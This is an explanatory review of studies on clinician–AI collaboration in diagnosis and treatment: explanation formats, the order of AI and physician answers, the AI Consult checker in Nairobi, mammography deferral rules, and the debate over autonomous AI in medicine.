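An explanation for an image classifier usually highlights the parts of the image that most influenced its output. In principle, a clinician who sees that the model relied on something irrelevant should disregard its advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

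A standard model with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce this drop.

The explanations did contain the information needed to spot the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this information, a clinician had to know what the highlighting meant, recognize that bone density is unrelated to these diseases and then disregard the prediction. A clinician who mistook the highlighted area for a sign of disease would have failed at the first step.

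Explanations helped more in a study where all the advice was correct. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis. Some images also had a mark showing where the abnormality was. The marks improved the performance of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7%, so that they did as well as the radiologists. The radiologists' gain of 3.4% could have been due to chance, although the marks seemed to help them considerably on the hardest image.

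This study cannot show whether the marks would protect anyone from an error. Some physicians may have checked the marked area and confirmed the finding, while others may just have become more willing to accept the advice. Both raise accuracy when the advice is always right, but only checking would help when it is wrong. The non-radiologists also rated the marked advice as higher in quality, so they may have improved partly because they were more willing to accept it.

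Even when AI advice helps, highlighting may add little to it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions. Adding highlighting raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

### Why an explanation protects only a reader who can check it

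Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among members of the public, the explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right, by about 13%, and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, by about 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students were more inclined than experienced doctors to accept wrong advice.

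If both figures are percentage points, the explained advice would help members of the public only if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34). A highly accurate tool could therefore raise their average accuracy while making its errors much harder for them to notice.

An invented example shows why expertise matters. Suppose an AI tool is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and explains every answer. An expert finds a flaw in 60% of the explanations for wrong answers and 10% of the explanations for right answers. A novice finds a flaw in 10% of each kind.

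| | Share of advice that is right when the reader finds no flaw | Share that is right when the reader finds a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 40% |
| Novice | 80% | 80% |

The expert now has a useful signal, because advice with a flawed explanation is more likely to be wrong than right. The novice still can't tell whether to accept the advice, but a fluent explanation may make them trust it more, as seems to have happened with the members of the public.

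Checking also requires evidence that the doctor can examine independently. A doctor can look at the mole if the model's reason for suspecting melanoma is an irregular border, but may have nothing to examine if the reason is that the patient resembles earlier patients who deteriorated. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, that a model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. A doctor can still check whether those reasons fit the patient, but sound reasons do not show that the model will be right about the next patient.

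This may partly explain why the physicians in the skin study resisted bad advice while the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did not. A written claim about a visible lesion is easier to check than a highlighted area whose meaning is unclear. But the tasks and the AI errors also differed between the studies. Resistance to bad advice is also less useful if the same doctors ignore good advice.

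### Step-by-step reasoning or a list of diagnoses

Spitzer and colleagues also compared three formats of advice from GPT-4. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's image challenge. Some radiologists worked without AI, and each of the others saw one format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

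| Output shown | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the top one | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the model's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. For the list, the last two columns refer to the top diagnosis.)

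Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists detect the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. Their gain came more from accepting correct diagnoses, and from a model that was right on one more case out of 20.

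The researchers tried two ways of accounting for differences in the model's accuracy between formats. Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead when they adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, but it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases where the model's answers were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. They note that this restriction excludes cases where AI support made a larger difference.

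The list's poor result is more worrying, because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop searching for a sixth. The comparison is slightly biased against the list, because its top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step answer was wrong in only four. Some of the extra errors may also have been especially convincing.

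### A sepsis tool that lost its advantage in complex cases

Treatment advice can vary more in format because several treatments may be reasonable. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that advises on fluids and on vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The model chooses among 12 treatments, each combining one of four fluid options with one of three vasopressor options. For each patient, it finds the 100 most similar cases in its training data, calculates the death rate for each treatment those patients received and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate.

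A weakness of this method is that a treatment may have a low death rate because doctors gave it to patients who were less ill in ways the model did not detect.

The researchers first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients it had not seen in training. They estimated what would have happened under its recommendations by giving more weight to occasions when doctors' decisions had matched them. The resulting score, which combined survival with changes in the severity of illness, was 2.97 points higher for the model than for the treating clinicians (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

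The model's advantage over clinicians disappeared in two kinds of complex case. It scored 1.43 points below them when the plausible treatments differed widely, and 2.98 points below them when patients had abnormal results in many organ systems. Neither deficit was statistically significant, so the data don't show that the clinicians were better in these cases. But in both groups the model did significantly worse, relative to clinicians, than it did in other patients. Its advantage among the most severely ill patients was close to the overall figure, which suggests that conflicting evidence, not severity, caused the difficulty.

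Next, 228 US critical care physicians treated complex cases based on real patients. Each physician decided on four to six cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case, and received no AI advice on one randomly chosen case. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI output. A decision counted as optimal if the chosen treatment had the highest rating for that patient. Each patient had between one and four top-rated treatments.

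The researchers assigned each physician to one advice format. Some saw the treatment with the lowest estimated death rate, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw one to three options to avoid.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed it | Odds of an optimal decision compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (p = 0.077) |
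| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (p = 0.98) |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (p = 0.74) |

No advice format differed significantly from working without AI. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did better than those who saw options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002), the only significant difference between formats. They also did better than those who saw options to consider, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.14). The experiment therefore gives no firm evidence that any format improved decisions, although the single recommendation looks promising.

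The result still surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians' own reasoning. Their earlier think-aloud study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, had proposed that AI tools do more than issue recommendations for doctors to accept or reject. In the new experiment, 23 physicians who saw options to avoid said they would rather be told what to do. One who saw options to consider found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

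### How physicians improved weak advice

Physicians who saw one recommendation made optimal decisions 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed it. They chose the exact treatment recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when working without AI. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, so the physicians did not do better simply by ignoring bad advice.

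Many physicians instead chose a treatment one step away from the recommendation. For example, if the model recommended fluid without a vasopressor, a physician might give the fluid and add one vasopressor. When the advice was poor, the share of decisions that used such neighbouring treatments rose from 25.5% without AI to 38.8% with it. When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The rise alone was not significant, but the difference between the two changes was.

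Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation, and think an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the case. Seven physicians, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, wrote that the AI had prompted them to think harder. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Seven comments are weak evidence for this explanation, but the physicians' decisions are consistent with it.

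Adaptation also worked partly because the poor recommendations were close to an optimal treatment. Treatments next to the recommended one were optimal far more often than those further away, so a physician who moved one step had a good chance of finding an optimal one. A small adjustment would not have been enough if the model had recommended the opposite of what the patient needed.

The other formats led to less useful behaviour. Physicians who saw a list of options to consider chose one of them in 38.5% of decisions, up from 15.6% without AI, and were no better at telling good lists from poor ones. When the list of options to avoid was poor, the share who chose a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, even though some of the listed treatments were good.

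These results suggest that not every conflict should be scored as advice followed or rejected. That scoring works for a fracture that is either present or absent, but it misses a physician who accepts part of a treatment plan and improves the rest.

### Before or after the doctor's own answer

The usual recommendation is for doctors to form a view before they see the AI advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with the reverse in *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), a trial with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. One group pasted each written case into the system and read its analysis before answering. The other group answered first, pasted in the case with their answers, read the analysis and then kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the system could also produce a table of agreements and disagreements, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

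| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI after the physician's own answer | 82% |
| AI before the physician's own answer | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median. The average of 87% is the fairer comparison with the other figures.

Physicians who used the AI scored significantly higher than those with conventional resources, whether they saw its analysis first or later. The difference between the two orders was not significant (3.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI analysis first scored significantly higher (8.9 points) on the final diagnosis and next steps.

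The physicians who consulted the AI after answering averaged 75% on their first answers and 82% on their revised ones. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the AI analysis and fell in 12. The improvement combines the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look at the case. A comparison group that revised its answers without AI would have separated the two.

Requiring doctors to answer before seeing the AI's advice therefore gave no measurable benefit in this trial, and may have made results worse. But the trial was a poor test of whether the requirement protects doctors from errors, because the AI scored higher than the doctors did. If a tool is usually right, a procedure that makes doctors defer to it will look good. The invented example below assumes that a doctor is right 75% of the time, that the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's, and that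 doctors accept the AI's answer in 80% of conflicts when they see it first and in 50% when they have already answered.

| Accuracy of the AI | Doctor's accuracy, AI first | Doctor's accuracy, AI second |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 82.5% |
| 60% | 63% | 67.5% |

The better order depends on the tool's accuracy, which may be high on common diseases and low on rare ones. Some evidence supports the assumption that doctors defer more when they see the advice first. Columbia DBMI reports that in the skin study, both physicians and members of the public deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when the recommendation came with a written explanation.

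The second opinion in Everett and colleagues' trial was also less independent than it appeared. In a sample of cases, the AI output included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had entered them first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. Model output tends to follow a clinician's view, so doctors who answer first should not show the model their answers until it has given its own.

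The trial may also help explain why ordinary access to GPT-4 had helped so little in the study by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, which used the same cases. Everett and colleagues told every physician to paste in the whole case, so nearly all received a full analysis, whereas doctors in the earlier trial could ask whatever they liked. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement, but their participants also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

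Having the physician answer first also leaves a record of whether the AI changed the decision, and it adds little time. Cases took 688 seconds on average when the physician answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did, but the difference was not significant.

### A checker that works in the background

A clinic can build the doctor-first order into its software, so that clinicians don't have to remember to ask for a second opinion. AI Consult does this in primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. As a clinician fills in the electronic record, the software sends the notes to a language model and shows a green signal if the model found no problem, yellow for a minor issue or red for a critical concern. The clinician can accept, change or ignore the model's suggestions.

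Such a checker can catch omissions that the clinician would never have asked about. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinician who said that, without the tool, she would have missed an infant's abnormal heart sound and sent the child home. The sound suggested a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

In the first large study, OpenAI and Penda Health examined nearly 40,000 visits in 2025 and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Fewer errors should make patients healthier, but this has to be tested separately.

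In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult itself, running a version based on GPT-4o. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

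| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Adjusted odds of failure | 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08) | 1 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the odds of failure were lower after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. The split of patients between the two groups varied widely by clinic. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 patients and those without it saw 24, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where the AI group saw most of its patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

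Even the adjusted result could be due to chance. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was sized to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and were more likely to judge the diagnosis appropriate when the officer had used the tool (odds ratio 1.74). The result for treatment plans was similar (1.71). Some of this improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, because officers could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record. The tool made no measurable difference to correct antibiotic use or to the treatment of high blood pressure.

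The trial also recorded how clinicians respond to conflicts in ordinary care. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 918 as at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the officers' decisions unjustified in 716 cases.

Under-reliance was therefore much more common than automation bias in these conflicts. In at least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the officer had not fully followed the advice. Partial acceptance was also less successful than in the sepsis experiment. At least 289 of the 573 partial acceptances were unjustified, a minimum that assumes every full acceptance and every refusal was unjustified too. However, the experts may not have known everything the officer learned from the patient, such as whether the patient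 could afford a test.

Low uptake of good advice may be one reason the tool did not clearly reduce treatment failures. Another is that about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without it, which left little room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The model cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics, but this excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

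### Showing where AI agents disagree

A single recommendation can hide that the evidence supports more than one conclusion. Some developers therefore divide a case among several AI agents (separately instructed components of one system) and show the clinician where the agents' assessments differ. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system built for psychiatrists, which uses data on sleep, movement and phone use to assess how a patient may change between appointments.

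Agents separately assess depression, anxiety, stress and sleep before seeing one another's conclusions. The system then combines the assessments, reviews the result and records the evidence, disagreements and revisions. For example, one agent might interpret a drop in activity as a sign of worsening depression, and another as a sign of poor sleep. The psychiatrist can see both interpretations and ask the patient what happened.

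Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians compared CHORAL with a single-agent system. They rated CHORAL significantly higher for showing alternative interpretations, giving them grounds to challenge its conclusions and helping them decide what to verify. It had no clear advantage for setting priorities or fitting into their work. These ratings are opinions about the display, and the study did not test whether seeing disagreements made clinicians' decisions more accurate.

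CHORAL's forecasts were also only modestly accurate. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each outcome equal weight, was 0.673, compared with 0.639 for the single agent and 0.672 for a rule that always predicts no change. CHORAL identified 40% of the patients whose symptoms went from low to high, whereas the no-change rule necessarily misses them all. Since their overall scores were almost the same, CHORAL must have made errors that the rule avoided.

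Clinicians also need time to resolve the disagreements they see. One of the 12 psychiatrists the researchers interviewed before building CHORAL said that "there simply is not time to read through lengthy text" during an appointment. The physician frustrated by opposing sepsis recommendations had a related complaint, because the display showed a conflict without helping to settle it. Disagreement between agents is most useful when it identifies a question the clinician can answer, such as whether a patient stayed at home because of low mood or a sprained ankle.

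## When should a disputed or uncertain case go to another reader?

A case should go to another reader if that reader is likely to correct an error and the error would do enough harm to justify the extra time. A hospital can identify such cases by the AI tool's uncertainty, which it can check before any clinician has looked, or by disagreement between the tool and the clinician, which is known only after both have given an answer. Either way, the hospital has to choose the threshold for another reading, who does it, and whether that person sees the earlier opinions. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where many programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram.

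### Letting the AI decide only when it is confident

Dutch researchers tested a rule under which an AI tool decides alone on the mammograms it is confident about, and two radiologists read the rest. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that they applied the rule to 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht. They chose the thresholds using examinations from half of the women and tested the rule on those from the other half.

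The AI gave each examination a probability of cancer. The researchers tried several measures of how uncertain that probability was and settled on entropy, which Wienholt and colleagues used to measure the spread of repeated answers. For a single yes-or-no probability p, it is:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when the probability is 50%. It is 0.97 at a probability of 40% and 0.14 at 2% or 98%, so low entropy means that the AI's probability is close to 0% or 100%. The AI either cleared the woman or recalled her for further tests when entropy was low, and two radiologists read the examination in the usual way when it was high.

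| | Two radiologists read everything | AI decides when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |

Entropy was a useful signal here. The AI's discrimination between women with and without cancer was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was not. One 67-year-old with cancer had a score of 40, below the level for recall, so the AI alone would have sent her home. Her uncertainty value was 0.86, high enough for the rule to pass her to the radiologists, both of whom had asked for more tests. (The formula gives 0.97 for a score of 40. The researchers used the average score of the most suspicious region, which is probably why their value differs.)

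The hybrid rule failed for a 52-year-old woman with a score of 30 and an uncertainty value of 0.57, which counted as certain. One of her two radiologists saw nothing wrong and the other saw a suspicious finding, and a further review led to her recall. She had ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Under the rule, no radiologist would have looked at her mammogram, so the disagreement that led to her diagnosis would not have happened.

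These results come from old records, and a live programme might do worse. When the AI would have recalled a woman the radiologists had cleared, nobody had done the tests that would show whether it was right. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of retrospective studies. The Utrecht radiologists had also read the uncertain examinations mixed in with easy ones, and they might tire sooner or recall more women if every image were difficult.

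Radiologists would probably save less than 38% of their time, because the examinations the AI is sure about tend to be quicker to read. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists spent, on average, 39 seconds on examinations that an AI had labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. With those times, the Dutch rule would save about 26%.

Under the rule, the AI would make about 19% of recalls without a radiologist reading the mammogram. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, said that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. The AI recalls between four and five women in every 1,000 examinations, so reviewing these cases would raise the share of examinations that radiologists read only from 61.9% to about 62.4%.

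A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation on past mammograms, using the AI in place of the second radiologist cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate the threshold because the new cases differed from the old ones.

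### When the clinician would do no better

A confidence threshold ignores how well the clinician would do on the cases it hands over. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past cases in which an AI tool and a clinician answered separately:

| AI confidence | Cases | AI right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 500 | 485 | 465 |
| 80% to 95% | 300 | 255 | 264 |
| Below 80% | 200 | 130 | 120 |
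| All | 1,000 | 870 | 849 |

If the hospital sends every case below 80% to the clinician, it gets 860 right answers, fewer than the AI alone would get. The least certain cases are hard for everyone, perhaps because the images are blurred. Sending every case below 95% gives 869, still no improvement on the AI alone. The best rule sends only the cases between 80% and 95% to the clinician and gets 879 right. For cases below 80%, a better image or another test would probably help more than another reader.

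A learned deferral rule finds such groups from past data. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) distinguishes systems that hand over any case the model is unsure of from "learning to defer", in which developers train the model to take account of the human experts as well. Learning to defer needs much more data. In the invented example, the clinician's lead in the middle group is 3 percentage points, and with 300 cases chance could easily produce that difference. The rule is also based on how the clinicians and the software performed in the past, so a hospital that hires new staff or updates the software has to check it again.

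Paat and Shen extend the idea to choosing among several experts. Their method uses a record of which categories each person tends to confuse, and for each image it selects the people most likely to be useful. In simulations with real people's answers, the selected groups were more accurate than randomly chosen ones. However, the images were everyday photographs. The method also assumes that the experts' errors are independent, which was not true of the trainees who read lung scans in He and colleagues' experiment. A radiology department could still use a simpler version, such as sending images with doubtful calcium deposits to the reader who has the best record with them.

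### When the radiologist sees nothing and the AI does

The German study, called PRAIM, is the largest test of using conflict to trigger further review. It covered 461,818 women who attended screening at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either found it suspicious, a panel that included both of them and a head radiologist decided whether to recall the woman.

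Radiologists could choose to use software from the company Vara, which labelled about six in ten examinations "normal" in the worklist. The software also had what the company calls a safety net. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert appeared and marked the region. The radiologist could then change the assessment or keep it. The alert came only after the radiologist's own reading, so it could not influence that reading.

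At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). The panels recalled 541 of the women with accepted alerts, and 204 had cancer, or one for every 11 alerts. Radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on an examination that triggered the safety net, so each of these cancers took very roughly 18 minutes of reading, plus the panel's time.

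Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist could have spotted some of them. The claim fits the overall result. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, and radiologists detected 1.0 more cancers per 1,000 in the group read with AI than in the group read without it (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7).

Some of the extra diagnoses may not have benefited the women. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were DCIS, which does not always become dangerous. Finding more of it can lead to unnecessary treatment. Only follow-up over several years can show how many of these women avoided a later, more serious cancer.

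PRAIM also recorded the opposite conflict, in which the AI labelled an examination normal but a radiologist was suspicious.

| Cases that reached the panel, AI group | Number | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 panel cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist accepted an alert | 1,077 | 541 | 204 | 189 |
| AI label was "normal" | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 | 2.5 |
| All panel cases | 32,341 | 11,603 | 1,679 | 52 |

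About 1 in 5 panel discussions that followed an accepted alert led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 1 in 400 that followed a suspicion about an examination the AI had classified as normal. A programme short of radiologists could therefore ask one more person to look at the AI-normal cases and save the full panel for the rest. Dropping the AI-normal cases altogether would mean missing some cancers, 20 out of 1,679 in this study.

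The 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected are harder to judge, because some rejections will have spared women a needless recall and others may have missed a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out. Until then, a programme could send every rejected alert to the panel. That would have added at most 1,156 cases to the 32,341 the panels discussed, an increase of less than 4%. If only three of those women had cancer, the extra discussions would have been as productive as those about AI-normal examinations.

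The "normal" label may itself have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among examinations that the AI rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (1.3 per 10,000) when at least one of them used the software and 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000) when neither did. Radiologists who see the label may look less carefully, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that it may reduce false alarms by exploiting automation bias. However, the numbers of cancers are small, and radiologists chose which software to use for each examination, so the two groups of examinations may have differed in other ways.

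That freedom of choice is also the study's main weakness. Some radiologists read the AI-normal examinations in Vara's software and then switched to another program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which changed the detection rates from 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the comparison group to 6.7 and 5.7. Vara also employed at least one author.

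### Who should read next, and what should they see?

Other screening studies gave the AI a different place in the sequence. Eisemann and colleagues summarize two of them alongside their own:

| Study | What the AI did | Cancers found, compared with standard reading | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Decided whether one or two radiologists would read | 20% more | 2.2%, up from 2.0% |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Took the place of one of two radiologists | 4% more | 4% fewer |
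| PRAIM | Labelled normal examinations and issued alerts | 17.6% more | 2.5% fewer (could be chance) |

The figures do not show which design is best, because the studies used different software in different populations, and the uncertainty around the 20% and the 17.6% is wide. But the designs differ in whether a radiologist must agree with the AI's finding before it reaches the panel. PRAIM required this. If the AI replaces a radiologist, as in ScreenTrustCAD, the panel also sees some findings that no radiologist noticed. A panel that dismisses these too quickly will lose most of the AI's benefit.

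The safety net in PRAIM returned the case to the radiologist who had just called it normal. This is quick, but it relies on people overruling themselves, which the dermatologists and endoscopists in earlier experiments seldom did. A fresh reader has no earlier answer to defend, and should preferably be someone whose mistakes differ from the first reader's and who has not already seen the AI output.

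Showing the new reader the earlier opinions involves a trade-off. A radiologist who knows that the AI flagged an image and a colleague cleared it may side with whichever they trust more, so the third opinion adds little. But a radiologist who hasn't seen those opinions may overlook the same faint spot as the first reader. A sensible compromise is to have the new reader record an opinion without help, then see the marked region and the earlier opinions before giving a final answer. German screening works roughly like this, with two independent readings followed by an open discussion. This approach takes longer, so a hospital might reserve it for conflicts in which a miss would be serious.

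The alert threshold determines how many such cases there are. Vara set the safety net to trigger on about 1.5% of examinations. With a lower threshold, the AI would find more cancers but raise many more false alarms, and this would be hard to see at first in the average of one cancer per 11 alerts. The programme should therefore measure the cancer rate separately for alerts just above the threshold. If only one in 300 of those alerts leads to a cancer, the programme can decide whether finding it justifies 300 more readings.

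### The argument for removing the human

All these rules assume that a human reader adds something. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and his co-authors disputed this in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they argue that AI alone is likely to do better than physicians, with or without AI, at the cognitive parts of medicine. They list these as taking a history, working out possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.

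Two of the authors have a commercial interest in this conclusion. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* identifies them as Neal Khosla, chief executive of the online medical company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla, founder of the investment firm Khosla Ventures. This is a reason to check the evidence carefully, though it does not make the argument wrong.

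The argument starts from the claim that AI already equals or beats physicians at the five tasks. The authors expect the gap to widen as AI improves and as physicians who depend on it lose their skills. Once AI is consistently better, physicians who can overrule it will introduce more errors than they correct, so oversight meant to make care safer would make it worse. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Emanuel expects doctors to make more mistakes when they overrule AI. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the authors think AI could be ready to work alone on some or many such tasks by 2030.

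Several earlier experiments support part of this argument. The German dermatologists and the Barrett's endoscopists would have done better if they had accepted every suggestion, and the physicians who used GPT-4 in Everett and colleagues' trial scored slightly below GPT-4 alone. But all of these clinicians could overrule the AI on any case, whereas a rule could give them only the cases on which they do better. In the invented example, the AI got more answers right than the clinician, 870 to 849, but the best division of cases between them produced 879. The argument's conclusion follows only if there is no identifiable group of cases on which physicians do better, and an average score cannot establish that.

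PRAIM offers them better support on one narrow task. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations that the AI labelled normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in standard reading, almost the same as with the radiologists, and recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. So on those examinations, the radiologists added many recalls but found few additional cancers. But the AI had a fixed set of images to judge and could leave the difficult ones to someone else, neither of which is true in a consultation with a breathless patient.

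*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published by BMJ Digital Health & AI in May, before the JAMA article appeared, made a similar point. It accepts that AI alone can outperform physicians who have access to AI on complex reasoning tasks, but compares those tasks to licensing exams, which isolate reasoning from the rest of practice. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji responds to the JAMA article and urges caution, citing medicine's long experience with quality improvement. Good performance on one step of care does not always make patients healthier. In the trial of AI Consult in Kenya, for example, recorded diagnoses improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

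### The AMA's reply

The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a report on the physician's role in the same week. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) says that practice must change as the technology does, but that the profession's core responsibilities remain, including clinical judgement and the patient's trust. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine.

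Whyte largely misses the article's claim. Patients may well prefer a human, and that matters, but it doesn't show that the human makes the diagnosis more accurate. Even if diagnosis is only part of medicine, the AI could still be better at it. His reply works better as a limit on what follows from the article, since someone must still find out what a patient fears or is willing to risk. The AMA represents physicians, so it too has an interest in the answer.

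In October the AMA took a position that is easier to test. Its new framework, which is not binding, applies to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Kallur, summarizing it for the National Law Review, quotes its central principle: "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." The framework covers what function the AI performs; what evidence shows that it can do so and what happens if it fails; what it may do and under whose oversight; and who is accountable.

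Under this principle, an AI tool with good enough evidence could in theory be allowed to act with less supervision, which is more than Whyte conceded in August. A hospital could also withdraw that permission. The framework calls for regular reviews of the evidence and the oversight, which suits software whose thresholds can be wrong for a new site. It has no standard for how much evidence is enough, at least in Kallur's summary.

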